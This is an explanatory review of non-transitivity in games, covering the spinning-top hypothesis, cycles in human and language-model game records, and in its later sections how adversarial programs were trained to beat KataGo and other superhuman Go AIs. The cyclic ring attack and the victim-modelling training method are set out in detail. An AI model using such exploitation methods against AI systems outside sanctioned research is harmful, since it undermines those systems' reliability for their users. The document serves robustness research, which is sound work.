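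By Theorem 3, if the training population includes every member of a Nash cluster, any newcomer that beats the whole population must belong to a higher cluster. A newcomer from the same cluster or a lower one would have been in the table when the method formed the fully included cluster, and the equilibrium mixture would have lost to it. That is impossible because an equilibrium never loses on average to anything in its own table.

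These guarantees are unattainable for weak players. In a layered game, every cycle stays within one layer, so a layer that contained Go's cycle would need at least 2^1000 strategies, and the population would need at least as many. If the top is narrow, the required population shrinks as players improve. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that tree search, a well-chosen network design and early training on human games all help by starting the learner above the widest part. They cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, whose training league included agents that looked for weaknesses in the others.

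Despite the guarantee in Theorem 3, a newcomer in a higher cluster that beats the training population may still lose to a strategy outside that population, even one from a lower cluster, just as Rock loses to D.

### The test on nine games

No one can list all the strategies of even a simple game. Noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 that differ in how they behave, so Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on samples. They used small board games for eight of the nine tables:

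- noughts and crosses, and a version in which making a line loses
- Connect Four
- Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides, on a 3×3 board
- Quoridor, a race in which players put up walls, on 3×3 and 4×4 boards

The ninth table came from agents that AlphaStar's training had produced.

For the board games, the researchers generated about 1,000 agents each using two kinds of tree search. They varied how deeply or how long the agents searched to cover a range of strengths, and gave agents with the same settings different random seeds so that they would choose moves differently. To fill the lower part of the spinning top, they added agents that searched for ways to lose. Every agent then played every other, and the researchers removed duplicates and applied Nash clustering to the payoff table.

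The clusters were small at the top and bottom and larger in between, though the height of the widest point varied between games. The researchers drew a bell-shaped curve through each game's cluster sizes. One reviewer thought the curve followed the data closely for Quoridor on the 4×4 board but rather poorly for AlphaStar, and asked for a measure of fit.

In simulations of training within the sampled tables, small populations kept cycling, while populations above a certain size stopped cycling and improved. This agrees with the theorems, though each learner could only choose from agents already in the sample.

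Other games did not have this shape, so the method does not produce it automatically. In Blotto, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever has more soldiers on a battlefield wins it. With six soldiers and three battlefields, (3, 3, 0) beats (2, 2, 2), which beats (1, 4, 1), which beats (3, 3, 0). No amount of practice leads to a division that beats all the others. The disc game described earlier is more extreme. If the sampled players surround the centre, some mixture of all of them ties with every player, so the first cluster contains the entire sample.

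Bertrand and colleagues later reanalysed these tables by splitting each into several disc games. The largest component was transitive for Go and AlphaStar, but cyclic for Blotto and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. They also used their model to predict a held-out fifth of the results from the rest, and it improved on Elo most in the cyclic games. This supports the idea that skill is the main factor in the sampled board games, but it is not independent confirmation, because the tables were the same and Czarnecki and Gidel worked on both papers. A table can also be mostly transitive and still have cycles among the strongest agents.

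### Does the top really narrow?

The proof about long cycles does not establish whether the top of the shape is narrow, so the evidence for a narrow top comes from the samples. Part of the narrowing may come from how people measure it. One common measure counts the three-player cycles that each player belongs to and compares the counts with average win rates. Each cycle includes one opponent that the player beats and one that beats it, so a player that beats a fraction w of n opponents and loses to the rest can belong to at most w(1 − w)n² cycles. That limit is 0.25n² for a player that beats half the field and about 0.01n² for one that beats 99% of it, so the counts must be small at both ends of the win-rate range in any game. *JiangJun* (2023), which reports a spinning top in xiangqi (Chinese chess), uses these counts alongside cluster sizes.

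Cluster sizes are a better test than the bell curve. A reviewer of Czarnecki and colleagues' paper asked whether a table of random wins and losses would produce the same curve, because most players in it would beat about half the others. It would produce a bell, but a very thin one. With 1,000 players, nearly all would beat between 45% and 55% of the field, whereas a real game has players who beat almost everyone. The equilibrium of a random table uses half the players on average, so the clusters would contain roughly 500, 250, 125 and so on, with the largest at the top. Random results therefore don't explain the shape that the researchers found.

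But cluster size is not a direct measure of cycling, even though the paper offers it as an alternative to the length of the longest cycle. The two measures differ greatly for the long cycle described above, in which only the lowest strategy beats the highest. Its equilibrium uses only the highest, second-highest and lowest strategies. The others then form a perfectly ordered list, so every later cluster contains one strategy. A cycle of 2^1000 strategies would therefore look extremely narrow by cluster size. Conversely, two unexploitable strategies that always draw with each other share the top cluster without being part of any cycle.

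We can also learn little from a 4×4 board about how the strongest programs for full-sized Go compare with one another. On a 3×3 board, a deep enough search can look ahead to the end of the game, and agents that play perfectly cannot beat one another. The upper end of the spinning top would then have to be narrow, because unexploitable players can't belong to a cycle. No program is known to play full-sized Go perfectly, so this argument can't be applied to the strongest ones.

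Even slightly imperfect players can form a cycle, such as three players of noughts and crosses who each play perfectly apart from one bad reply.

| Player | Opening move | Only mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Centre | Answers an edge opening in a far corner |
| Ben | Corner | Answers a centre opening on an edge |
| Cat | Edge | Answers a corner opening on an edge |

When Ann moves first against Ben, she opens in the centre, he makes his mistake and she wins. When Ben moves first, he opens in a corner, Ann answers correctly and they draw. Ann therefore beats Ben over the two games. In the same way, Ben beats Cat and Cat beats Ann. All three would do extremely well against ordinary opponents, but they form a cycle. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which only requires cycles to become less common near the top.

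A sample could easily miss players like these, because agents built in the same way tend to have similar faults. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) shows that similar players are likely to be close to transitive in almost any game where small changes in the players have small, smooth effects on results. The disc game illustrates why. Take two players near the point (0.8, 0), one at (0.8 + a, b) and the other at (0.8 + c, d). The first player's margin is

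0.8(d − b) + (ad − bc)

The first term is a difference in ratings, and only the second can produce cycles. If both players are within 0.1 of the point, the first term can be as large as 0.16, but the second never exceeds 0.01. These players would look almost perfectly ranked, although the game as a whole has no ranking. If the strongest agents in the nine-game study were more alike than the average ones, that similarity alone could have made the top look narrow. Researchers would have to compare strong agents built in very different ways to rule this out.

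The bottom of the shape also has a sampling problem. One reviewer pointed out that nobody designs agents to lose in practice and suggested random play as a more natural lower limit. Without agents designed to lose, the shape might be closer to a cone. This matters less for the question of strength, because nobody relies on the order of the worst players.

The most serious gap is that nobody had trained any of the board-game agents to beat a particular strong one. The AlphaStar agents are a partial exception, because of the league. Adding a single such agent can change the clusters. Suppose a sample contains a champion, a professional and an amateur, each of whom always beats those below. Nash clustering puts each in its own cluster. Now add an attacker that always beats the champion but loses to the other two. The champion beats the professional, the professional beats the attacker and the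 attacker beats the champion, so the new equilibrium uses each of them a third of the time. The top cluster grows from one strategy to three, with the amateur alone below it, even though the results between the original players are unchanged.

Wang and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in full-sized Go, and they present it as a challenge to the idea that play at this level should be mostly transitive. Czarnecki and colleagues were aware of the danger and mention that human players had found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program. Their samples are good evidence that agents built to play well become easier to rank as they improve. But an agent trained to beat one particular opponent may win in a way that the players in the sample were not built to look for.

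## Cycles in the records of people, programs and language models

Researchers generated most of the agents in the spinning-top samples specifically for those samples. Records of real games and tournaments provide a separate check, because most of the players in them were trying to win and had developed their own styles.

### Human chess and xiangqi

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected over a billion games from the websites Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. Lichess hosted far more games in later years, so they sampled 120,000 from each month to give every month equal weight.

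Most pairs of players on these sites have never played each other, so the researchers grouped players by rating and treated each rating range as a single player. They averaged the scores of the games between each two ranges, counting 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and gave each colour equal weight. If the sample had no games in which one range played a given colour against another, they used the score that the Elo formula predicts. They then applied Nash clustering and counted the three-player cycles that each range belonged to, treating any average above zero as a win.

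In every year and on both sites, both measures of non-transitivity peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. In simulated training on the same tables, populations of at least 50 settled instead of cycling. Most players are also rated between 1300 and 1700, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people get stuck there because they meet so many styles that counter their own. But rating systems of this kind typically start newcomers at a fixed rating, which would also concentrate players in the middle.

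The result fits the spinning-top model, but the method could have produced much of it. Neighbouring ranges are almost equal in strength, so the weaker one often comes out ahead by chance. If two ranges are ten points apart, Elo predicts an average margin of about 0.03. After 100 games without draws, the standard error is 0.1, and the weaker range would be ahead about 39% of the time. Errors like this can make cycles appear in the results when there are none.

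Filling the gaps with Elo predictions has the opposite effect, because those predictions are always transitive. Three rating ranges whose players have never met therefore cannot form a cycle. Players are scarce at the top and bottom of the scale, where gaps are probably most common, so cycles could become rarer there even if real play were no more transitive. Simulating players with a strict order, using the same numbers of games and the same gap-filling, would show how much of the peak comes from the method. Sanjaya and colleagues do not report such a simulation.

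Grouping by rating can also hide real cycles. If person A reliably beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all three might be rated 1500 and fall into the same range. Even if they were in separate ranges, their results would be averaged with those of many others.

*JiangJun* applies the same procedure to over 10,000 games of xiangqi from the website PlayOK. The clusters were again largest at middling ratings, and cycles were most common among rating ranges with average win rates between 40% and 60%. However, the dataset has few games for each pairing of ranges. Dividing the ratings into 50 ranges, for example, would give 1,225 pairings with an average of about eight games each, and many would have none.

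The same researchers also found an apparent cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program trained by self-play. The first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. (The text names the second version as the winner of the last match, presumably by mistake, since that contradicts the first result.) Each pair played at least 100 games. If two players were equal, a given one would score 54 or more in about a quarter of 100-game matches, so the 54% result could easily be chance. If 54% is the true rate, it would take about 600 games to put it two standard errors above 50%.

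### How draws affect engine tournaments

Tournaments between the best chess engines could test for cycles at a much higher level of play, but frequent draws make small differences hard to detect. Suppose one engine wins 60% of the games that are not drawn. The table gives its overall score, counting a draw as half a win, and the number of games needed to put its lead two standard errors above zero.

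| Share of games drawn | Overall score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | about 100 |
| 50% | 55% | about 200 |
| 90% | 51% | about 1,000 |
| 98% | 50.2% | about 5,000 |

About 100 decisive games are needed in every row. Testing a suspected cycle of three engines takes three such matches, which would be about 3,000 games at a draw rate of 90%. The games must also differ from one another, and if both engines always choose the same move in the same position, replaying an opening repeats the earlier game. Organisers can start from openings that favour one side and let each engine play both colours. This should produce more decisive games, but the results then describe only play from those openings.

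Draws also limit the margins in a cycle. A cycle could still exist if 90% of games were drawn, but no engine could score above 55% against the next. Even engines that nearly always draw with one another may lose to an opponent that exploits a particular weakness.

### Language models and false cycles

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) reports contests between language models at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. The chess was far below engine level, and two of the eleven models usually needed more than five retries a game after illegal or badly formatted moves. Each pair of models played 40 games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished first with a rating of 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview second with 1297, but their margins of error were about 100 points. When games started from 20 popular openings instead, the two swapped places.

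In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands. GPT-5 mini finished last, losing about 95 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets). But it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which lost only 15 big blinds per 100 hands overall. This does not establish a cycle, because other models may beat both of them. Whether there is a cycle also depends on whether winning means taking more matches or more chips, since a player can win most matches by a little and lose the rest by a lot.

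Werewolf is the best test of the three because it has the most games, 31,472. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate other players at night. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove someone. The researchers counted one model as beating another whenever it scored higher in a game. These comparisons put eight models in a strict order, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview down to GPT-5 mini, with no cycles.

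They then drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from these games, allowing repeats. The samples contained 0.047 cycles on average, so at least 95% had none. When they reduced each sample to 1,000 games, the average rose to 2.048. The models and the pool of games were the same, so the extra cycles came from having too few games.

If A beats B, B beats C, and C happens to beat A, the results form a cycle even though A is really the best. A wrong result may also just swap two players in the ranking, as when A is slightly better than B but happens to lose to it. Cycles caused by chance are most likely when players are closely matched, as the second, third and fourth models in Werewolf were, with Elo ratings of 124, 122 and 110.

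Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 54% of the time. These players are transitive, but their results can still form a false cycle, with roughly these chances:

| Games per pair | Chance of a false cycle |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 400 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.05% |

Playing more games doesn't always remove cycles that arise by chance. Ignoring tied matches, the results of three equally strong players form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many games they play. The margins in win rate shrink towards zero as they play more, so a study should report the margins as well as the number of cycles.

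Researchers can test a suspected cycle by playing a new set of games between its members. Each player's winning margin over the next has to be too large for chance to explain, so the cycle is only as well supported as its weakest result. New games matter because a search through a large table of results is likely to find some cycles by luck. Eight players, for example, form 56 groups of three, and each group can cycle in two directions.

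To test a whole table of results for cycles, researchers can simulate many tournaments between players with a strict order of strength, keeping the real schedule and draw rate. Real cycles are likely if the actual table contains more cycles than nearly all of the simulated ones. The simulated players need realistic differences in strength, because closely matched players produce more false cycles. They also shouldn't all follow the Elo formula, since players can be transitive without fitting it.

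The Werewolf ranking is well supported as an average over many teams and roles, but it is weaker evidence of how two models would fare against each other. A model's result also depends on six players other than the two being compared, so the average may hide its advantage over a particular rival. Each game works like a vote that ranks the winning side above the losing side. The totals can contain a cycle even though no single game can, just as Ma and colleagues note that a group's preferences can be cyclic when every member's are consistent.

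### Elo ratings in a negotiation tournament

Two-player negotiation gives a more direct comparison. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games between 15 language-model agents. One agent, the holder, starts with $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. The other, the requester, has up to ten turns to persuade the holder to donate. The agent that ends with more than half the money wins. Every agent plays both roles against every other.

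The researchers gave each agent a separate Elo rating for each role, and these ratings correctly predicted the winner in 90.0% of games. The ratings were calculated from those same games, so the figure does not measure how well Elo would predict new ones. Holders won 83.2% of all games, so always picking the holder would be nearly as accurate. In the fifth of games where the ratings most favoured the requester, requesters won only 54.3%. Most of the correct predictions therefore probably came from games whose winner was never in much doubt.

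Lanctot and colleagues found that Elo is reliable in practice, but they judged ranking methods by how closely each recovered a true ranking, which assumes that one exists.

A better guide to possible cycles is how much the result depends on the particular pairing. Suppose the amount transferred is always the requester's skill at asking plus the holder's weakness at refusing. When A and B have played both roles, A's lead is the amount it took from B minus the amount B took from A:

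(ask_A + weak_B) − (ask_B + weak_A) = (ask_A − weak_A) − (ask_B − weak_B)

Each agent then has a single overall strength, its asking skill minus its weakness, so average winnings cannot form a cycle. A cycle requires some agents to do unusually well or badly against particular opponents.

Sadab and colleagues estimate that these pairing effects account for 3.0% of the variation in the share transferred, compared with 46.7% for the holder's identity and 2.1% for the requester's. Nearly all the rest is variation between games with the same two agents in the same roles. The small pairing effects suggest that large cycles are unlikely among these 15 agents, though close rivals could still form small ones. The estimate is uncertain because each pair played only four or six games in each arrangement of roles.

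### Opponents missing from the records

A tournament can reveal cycles only among the players that enter it, and specialists are unlikely to qualify. An attacker that beats only the champion, like the one in the earlier example, creates cycles but has a poor record. If it joined nine players in a strict order, it would win only one of its nine matches and tie for last with the weakest player. An organiser who invited the players with the best records would leave it out, and the remaining results would contain no cycles.

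Human records have the same problem. If players mostly meet opponents of similar rating, a low-rated specialist will seldom face a champion. When there were no games between two rating ranges, Sanjaya and colleagues used Elo ratings to predict the result, so their method would predict a win for the champion. If the two did meet, the method would average their game with any others between the same ranges, which could hide the specialist's win.

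Three holders in the negotiation tournament each played about 70 games without losing. This suggests that each would lose less than about 4% of games against the same mix of opponents. The rate could be higher against a requester trained to exploit that holder, or against one allowed to use the threats and deception that the rules prohibited.

Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to copy successful requesters. Against two holders it had not trained on, its average share of the money rose from 43.6% to 68.0%, but it took only 2.1% from a holder trained to copy refusals. However, copying requesters that do well in general is different from practising against one particular opponent until something works, which is how Wang and colleagues found their winning attacks in Go.

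## Weak programs trained to beat superhuman Go programs

Specialists rarely appear in tournaments, so researchers who want to study them have to train their own. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained them against simulated robots that had learned to compete through self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacker played as the blocker and trained for less than 3% as long as the runner had. It never stood up and lay contorted on the ground, but it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

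The runner's inputs included the positions of its opponent's joints. When the researchers replaced these with fixed values, the runner won 99% of games against the attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning because of what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Against an ordinary blocker, however, the modified runner lost 78% of games, compared with 47% for the original, so neither version was better against both opponents. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games.

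These robots were well below human ability and didn't search ahead. Timbers and colleagues applied the same idea to Go programs that do search ahead. Their attacker also uses tree search, but it predicts the victim's replies using the victim's own network. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search and in 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the copy's strength was anywhere from about the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human.

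An earlier version of the paper by Timbers and colleagues shows two difficulties with such attacks. In Go, the attacker won only because of how computers score a finished game, and it would have lost under human scoring. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a version of the victim from early in training but made no progress against later ones. The researchers think it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

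### Rules of Go that the attacks use

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

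Under the computer rules in these matches, each player then scores a point for each of their stones on the board and for every empty point that only their stones surround. An empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. White gets an extra 6.5 points for moving second.

Human players also remove "dead" stones, those both players agree could not escape capture, before counting. The computer rules leave most of these stones on the board unless the opponent has captured them. A player who is far ahead can therefore lose by passing before capturing the opponent's dead stones.

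### How the attackers trained

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They used a version that did not learn during the attack. They could give its network any position and get its move probabilities and win estimate, as can anyone who runs a copy of the program, but they did not use the network's internal weights. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

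Training KataGo for longer would also have produced a program that beats KataGo, simply by being better at Go. The researchers therefore tracked how much compute they used to train the attacker and looked for a cycle, in which the attacker beats KataGo but loses to players that KataGo beats.

The attacker's network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about one forty-eighth of the computation per position. It learned from games against KataGo instead of against itself. The network trained only on positions where the attacker was to move, because including KataGo's turns would have trained it to imitate KataGo.

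The attacker also used a modified search. In self-play, a program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does, which is true when the opponent is a copy. An attacker that searched this way would miss mistakes that only its victim makes. For its own turns in the search, the attacker chose moves in the usual way, but for KataGo's turns it drew a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave.

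This treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate method runs KataGo's full search every time its turn comes up in the attacker's tree. If the attacker examines 600 positions and KataGo uses 4,096 visits, it could evaluate about 2.5 million positions per move. The researchers used the method that needs less compute for training and most of their tests.

An attacker that starts with a random network would lose every game to the latest KataGo, which is probably why the chess attack failed. Wang and colleagues avoided this by first training the attacker against weaker versions from earlier in KataGo's training, and moving to the next version when the attacker won more than half its games. The attacker could also learn from defeats, because its network had to predict more than the winner, such as who would own each point at the end of the game.

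### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the latest version of KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days on a V100, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. The attacker scored its corner, but its scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring much of the area around them.

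In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but KataGo lost by an average of about 86 points.

The passes were real mistakes and not just a trick of the scoring, although KataGo would have won most of these games under human rules. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these computer rules and received them as an input, and that they had switched off the features that make it play more like a person. But the passes are little evidence of how well KataGo fights for territory, and a small amount of search largely prevented them. The attacker won only 15% of games when KataGo had eight visits. When the attacker used the more accurate search, it won 88%, but this fell to 8% when KataGo had 16 visits.

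An earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win.

The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while the result was still open. This barely affected its strength in normal play, and the first attacker lost all 1,600 games against the new version. The researchers next trained a second attacker against this version.

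### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues call the second attacker the cyclic attacker because it surrounds and captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. The cycle is this loop of stones, not a loop of players who beat one another. Once the attacker could beat the latest KataGo playing without search, they increased KataGo's search visits in steps up to 131,072, requiring the attacker to reach a 75% win rate before each increase.

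Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had trained on, but many of them took a lot of compute because KataGo was searching deeply. A version from about halfway through training, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

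The attack also worked when the researchers removed the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits throughout. It won 72% of its 50 games against KataGo at ten million visits, so its true win rate is plausibly between about 58% and 84%, which is still above 50%. If 72% is accurate, the bound on win rates implies that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.44. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so few people could use this much search as a defence.

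Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits, and that at 512 visits it is over 600 Elo points above the top-rated human. The estimate links KataGo to human players through another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Adding up rating differences in this way assumes that Elo ratings are transitive, and the paper itself documents a failure of transitivity. However, the programs in the chain were all built to play well in general, and such estimates are most likely to hold for programs of that kind. The estimated lead at 4,096 visits is also large enough that KataGo would still be ahead of the top-rated human if the estimate had a sizeable error.

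More search helped KataGo avoid some mistakes. A Go expert on the team chose ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an older version of the attacker. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo, at a million visits, lost to the final attacker, it still chose a losing move at a billion visits.

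One reason is that the final attacker set its traps further ahead. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits. A longer gap gives the search more continuations to check, and if KataGo's network treats the ring as safe, the search will probably spend little time on moves that save it.

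### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

In a typical game, the attacker first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join to form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game the researchers describe, the attacker built the inner group on move 20 and began surrounding the ring around move 74, but KataGo could still have saved itself just before move 189. The researchers say that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

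KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move of that game. In most games, the estimate stays above 99% for a long time, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The high early estimates are partly justified, because the attacker opens badly and good play from there would beat it. The estimates are more clearly wrong later, when the network still predicts a win even though the ring can no longer escape. The attacker's estimates are less confident and change more gradually.

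In an online discussion of the attack, David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network may overcount the liberties of ring-shaped groups. At each layer, a point on the board receives information only from its neighbours, so information about a large group has to travel through many layers. The network may learn to pass a running count of liberties from stone to stone. On a simple chain with three liberties, the count stops at three when it reaches the far end. On a ring with three liberties, the count can return to where it started, and if the network doesn't record which liberties it has already counted, the total rises to six on a second trip around and nine on a third. A ring that is about to run out of liberties would then look very safe.

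A more careful method of counting would be harder to learn and would rarely help KataGo in ordinary games. Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of them contain large rings whose survival is in doubt. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right, though he had no direct evidence of double counting.

Experiments support the idea that the ring itself causes the error. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of a single stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the change hardly affected the score or the safety of any group. A few parts of one middle layer of the network also responded very differently to the two positions. This shows that the network is sensitive to closed rings, though some error other than double counting could produce the same result.

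### Players who beat the attacker

The cyclic attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at the game, beat it by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. The test was not quite fair, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, because the attacker predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of Wang would have helped much, since the attacker often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

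A larger test on KGS, an online Go server, gave a similar result. The attacker played over 2,300 games there in a month and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so these players form a cycle.

A similar cycle exists among programs alone. Without search, the latest KataGo beats a weaker, earlier version, the earlier version beats the passing attacker, and the passing attacker beats the latest KataGo. As the passing attacker trained against the latest KataGo, its win rate against the earlier version fell to about 22%. The cyclic attacker was also much less successful against a very early, weak version than against later ones. When that version was far ahead, it often played unnecessary defensive moves, and some of these happened to break up the attack.

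### Attacks on other programs, and by people

Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), two other superhuman programs. These wins also came from capturing rings. The attacker lost most of its games against both programs, but an ordinary novice would almost never win. One of the paper's authors said in the discussion with Wu that anyone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would probably rank in the world's top 250.

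The attacker was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three made the same error. He thinks an attacker trained directly against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would win consistently. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a new training run, since the programs might differ in how readily they form rings.

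People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits.

Pelrine won even after giving the KGS bot a nine-stone handicap. With that advantage, a professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. Shin Jin-seo, playing ordinary Go in 2026, beat KataGo only with a handicap in his favour.

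Pelrine's wins show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on calculating KataGo's replies. A player must build an inner group, get the program to surround it, then surround the resulting ring and capture it before the program responds. The player also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the researchers' own summary, reports that the Chinese program Fine Art has a similar weakness. Other people have since beaten Fine Art, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero this way.

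Pelrine's results show that someone who could not win by playing normally can win with the right plan. They are not another case of a novice beating a champion, because Pelrine is much better at Go than the program he learned from. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this plan before, even though many professionals and enthusiasts had played KataGo since 2019. Ordinary competition therefore did not reveal a weakness that people could exploit easily once they knew about it.

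### Is the spinning-top model wrong?

KataGo beats professionals, who beat novices, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, all by very large margins. Wang and colleagues therefore see this cycle as a challenge to the spinning-top model, which predicts that such cycles are rare at this level of play.

KataGo may still be below the skill level at which non-transitivity shrinks, and that level could be far above the best human. KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94 at 4,096 visits, so it is far from optimal play. The attacker's win rate also falls as KataGo searches more, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

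However, the model includes no threshold of strength above which cycles become rare. If researchers can dismiss every new cycle by saying that its members are too weak, no result from imperfect players can count against the model, and it would be little help in predicting which of two existing programs will win. Progress between versions of KataGo was also uneven. Two attackers, one trained against the latest version and the other against an earlier, weaker version, each did better against the version they had trained against. The latest version had lost some of the earlier one's weaknesses but had others of its own.

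Another explanation is that the original study did not include the right opponents. This has strong support, because the cyclic attacker won only on boards of at least 12×12, where it had room to build a ring, and the study's largest Go board was 4×4. Its samples could not have contained this attack. Even on a full-sized board, ordinary strong players would rarely have tested KataGo on large rings.

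But this only explains why the study missed such cycles. It does not establish that the top would look narrow if the sample included specialists. Researchers could test this by training attackers against programs of many strengths, using the same amount of computing for each. If the attackers won less often against stronger programs, or had to become good Go players themselves, that would support the model.

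The attack also does not contradict any proof by Czarnecki and colleagues, because their theorems about clusters order groups of strategies rather than pairs.

This defence works better for the theorems than for the claim about the shape. As in the earlier example with a champion, the attacker would join KataGo and a professional in the top cluster, so adding this very weak Go player would widen the top. A program that beat all three would form a new top cluster by itself. (Later versions of KataGo, which trained on positions with rings, beat the original attacker.) The width of the top therefore depends heavily on which programs are in the table.

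The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. KataGo was far enough from perfect play to have a serious weakness, and the original samples contained nothing that could exploit it. The model may still describe how strong general players usually compare, but it does not justify assuming that a superhuman program will beat every weaker opponent.

### Should these programs be called superhuman?

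The results led to a dispute about what "superhuman" means. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post explaining the attack for a general audience, argues against the label because strong human players can beat the strongest programs. Readers objected to an earlier title, *Go has been un-solved*, because a game is solved only when someone knows its result under perfect play, and full-sized Go has never been solved. The author agreed to change the title, though he thought its meaning had been clear.

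The strongest reason not to call these versions of KataGo superhuman is that their mistake is so basic. We would normally expect a superhuman player to avoid errors that a beginner would notice, and Pelrine could exploit this one repeatedly, even with a large handicap against him. If a superhuman program is one that no human can beat regularly, these versions do not qualify.

People who defend the label point to how Pelrine learned the method. One commenter in the discussion with Wu argued that people were carrying out a plan a computer had discovered using a substantial fraction of KataGo's training budget. He compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, and doubted that the win would really be yours. Another replied that he would certainly use a computer to study Carlsen's games and play any winning idea it found.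 Players at every level prepare for opponents, so computer help alone is not a good reason to dismiss Pelrine's wins.

A better argument for the defenders is that a person who lost a large ring would probably watch for it in the next game, while the fixed version of KataGo could not learn from its defeats. Wang and colleagues mention this advantage when they discuss the program's ranking on KGS. Human players can keep looking for weaknesses in a bot that never changes, but nobody can test a human champion in the same way, because the champion can learn between games.

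Exploitability doesn't settle the question either. KataGo with search beats professionals almost every time, so by the same bound, their exploitability is also close to the maximum. KataGo's weakness is unusual because a player with very little general skill can exploit it, in this case a program that novices can beat.

Both Gleave and Wu now qualify the term "superhuman". Gleave says in a Scientific American article that his team has started calling such programs "typically superhuman". Wu describes them as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". These descriptions are more accurate than a simple yes or no because they separate a program's results against ordinary opponents from its results against someone who knows its weakness. A program's average still depends on its opponents, though, and KataGo's would fall if enough of them learned to build rings.

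## Attempts to remove the weakness from Go programs

Anyone who knows about the cyclic attack can defend against it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties, and a superhuman program ought to be able to learn this too. Go is also a favourable game for building defences. Attackers can only make legal moves, and a program need not play worse to become harder to exploit, since a perfect player would have no weaknesses. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. Every defended program lost most of its games to at least one new attacker.

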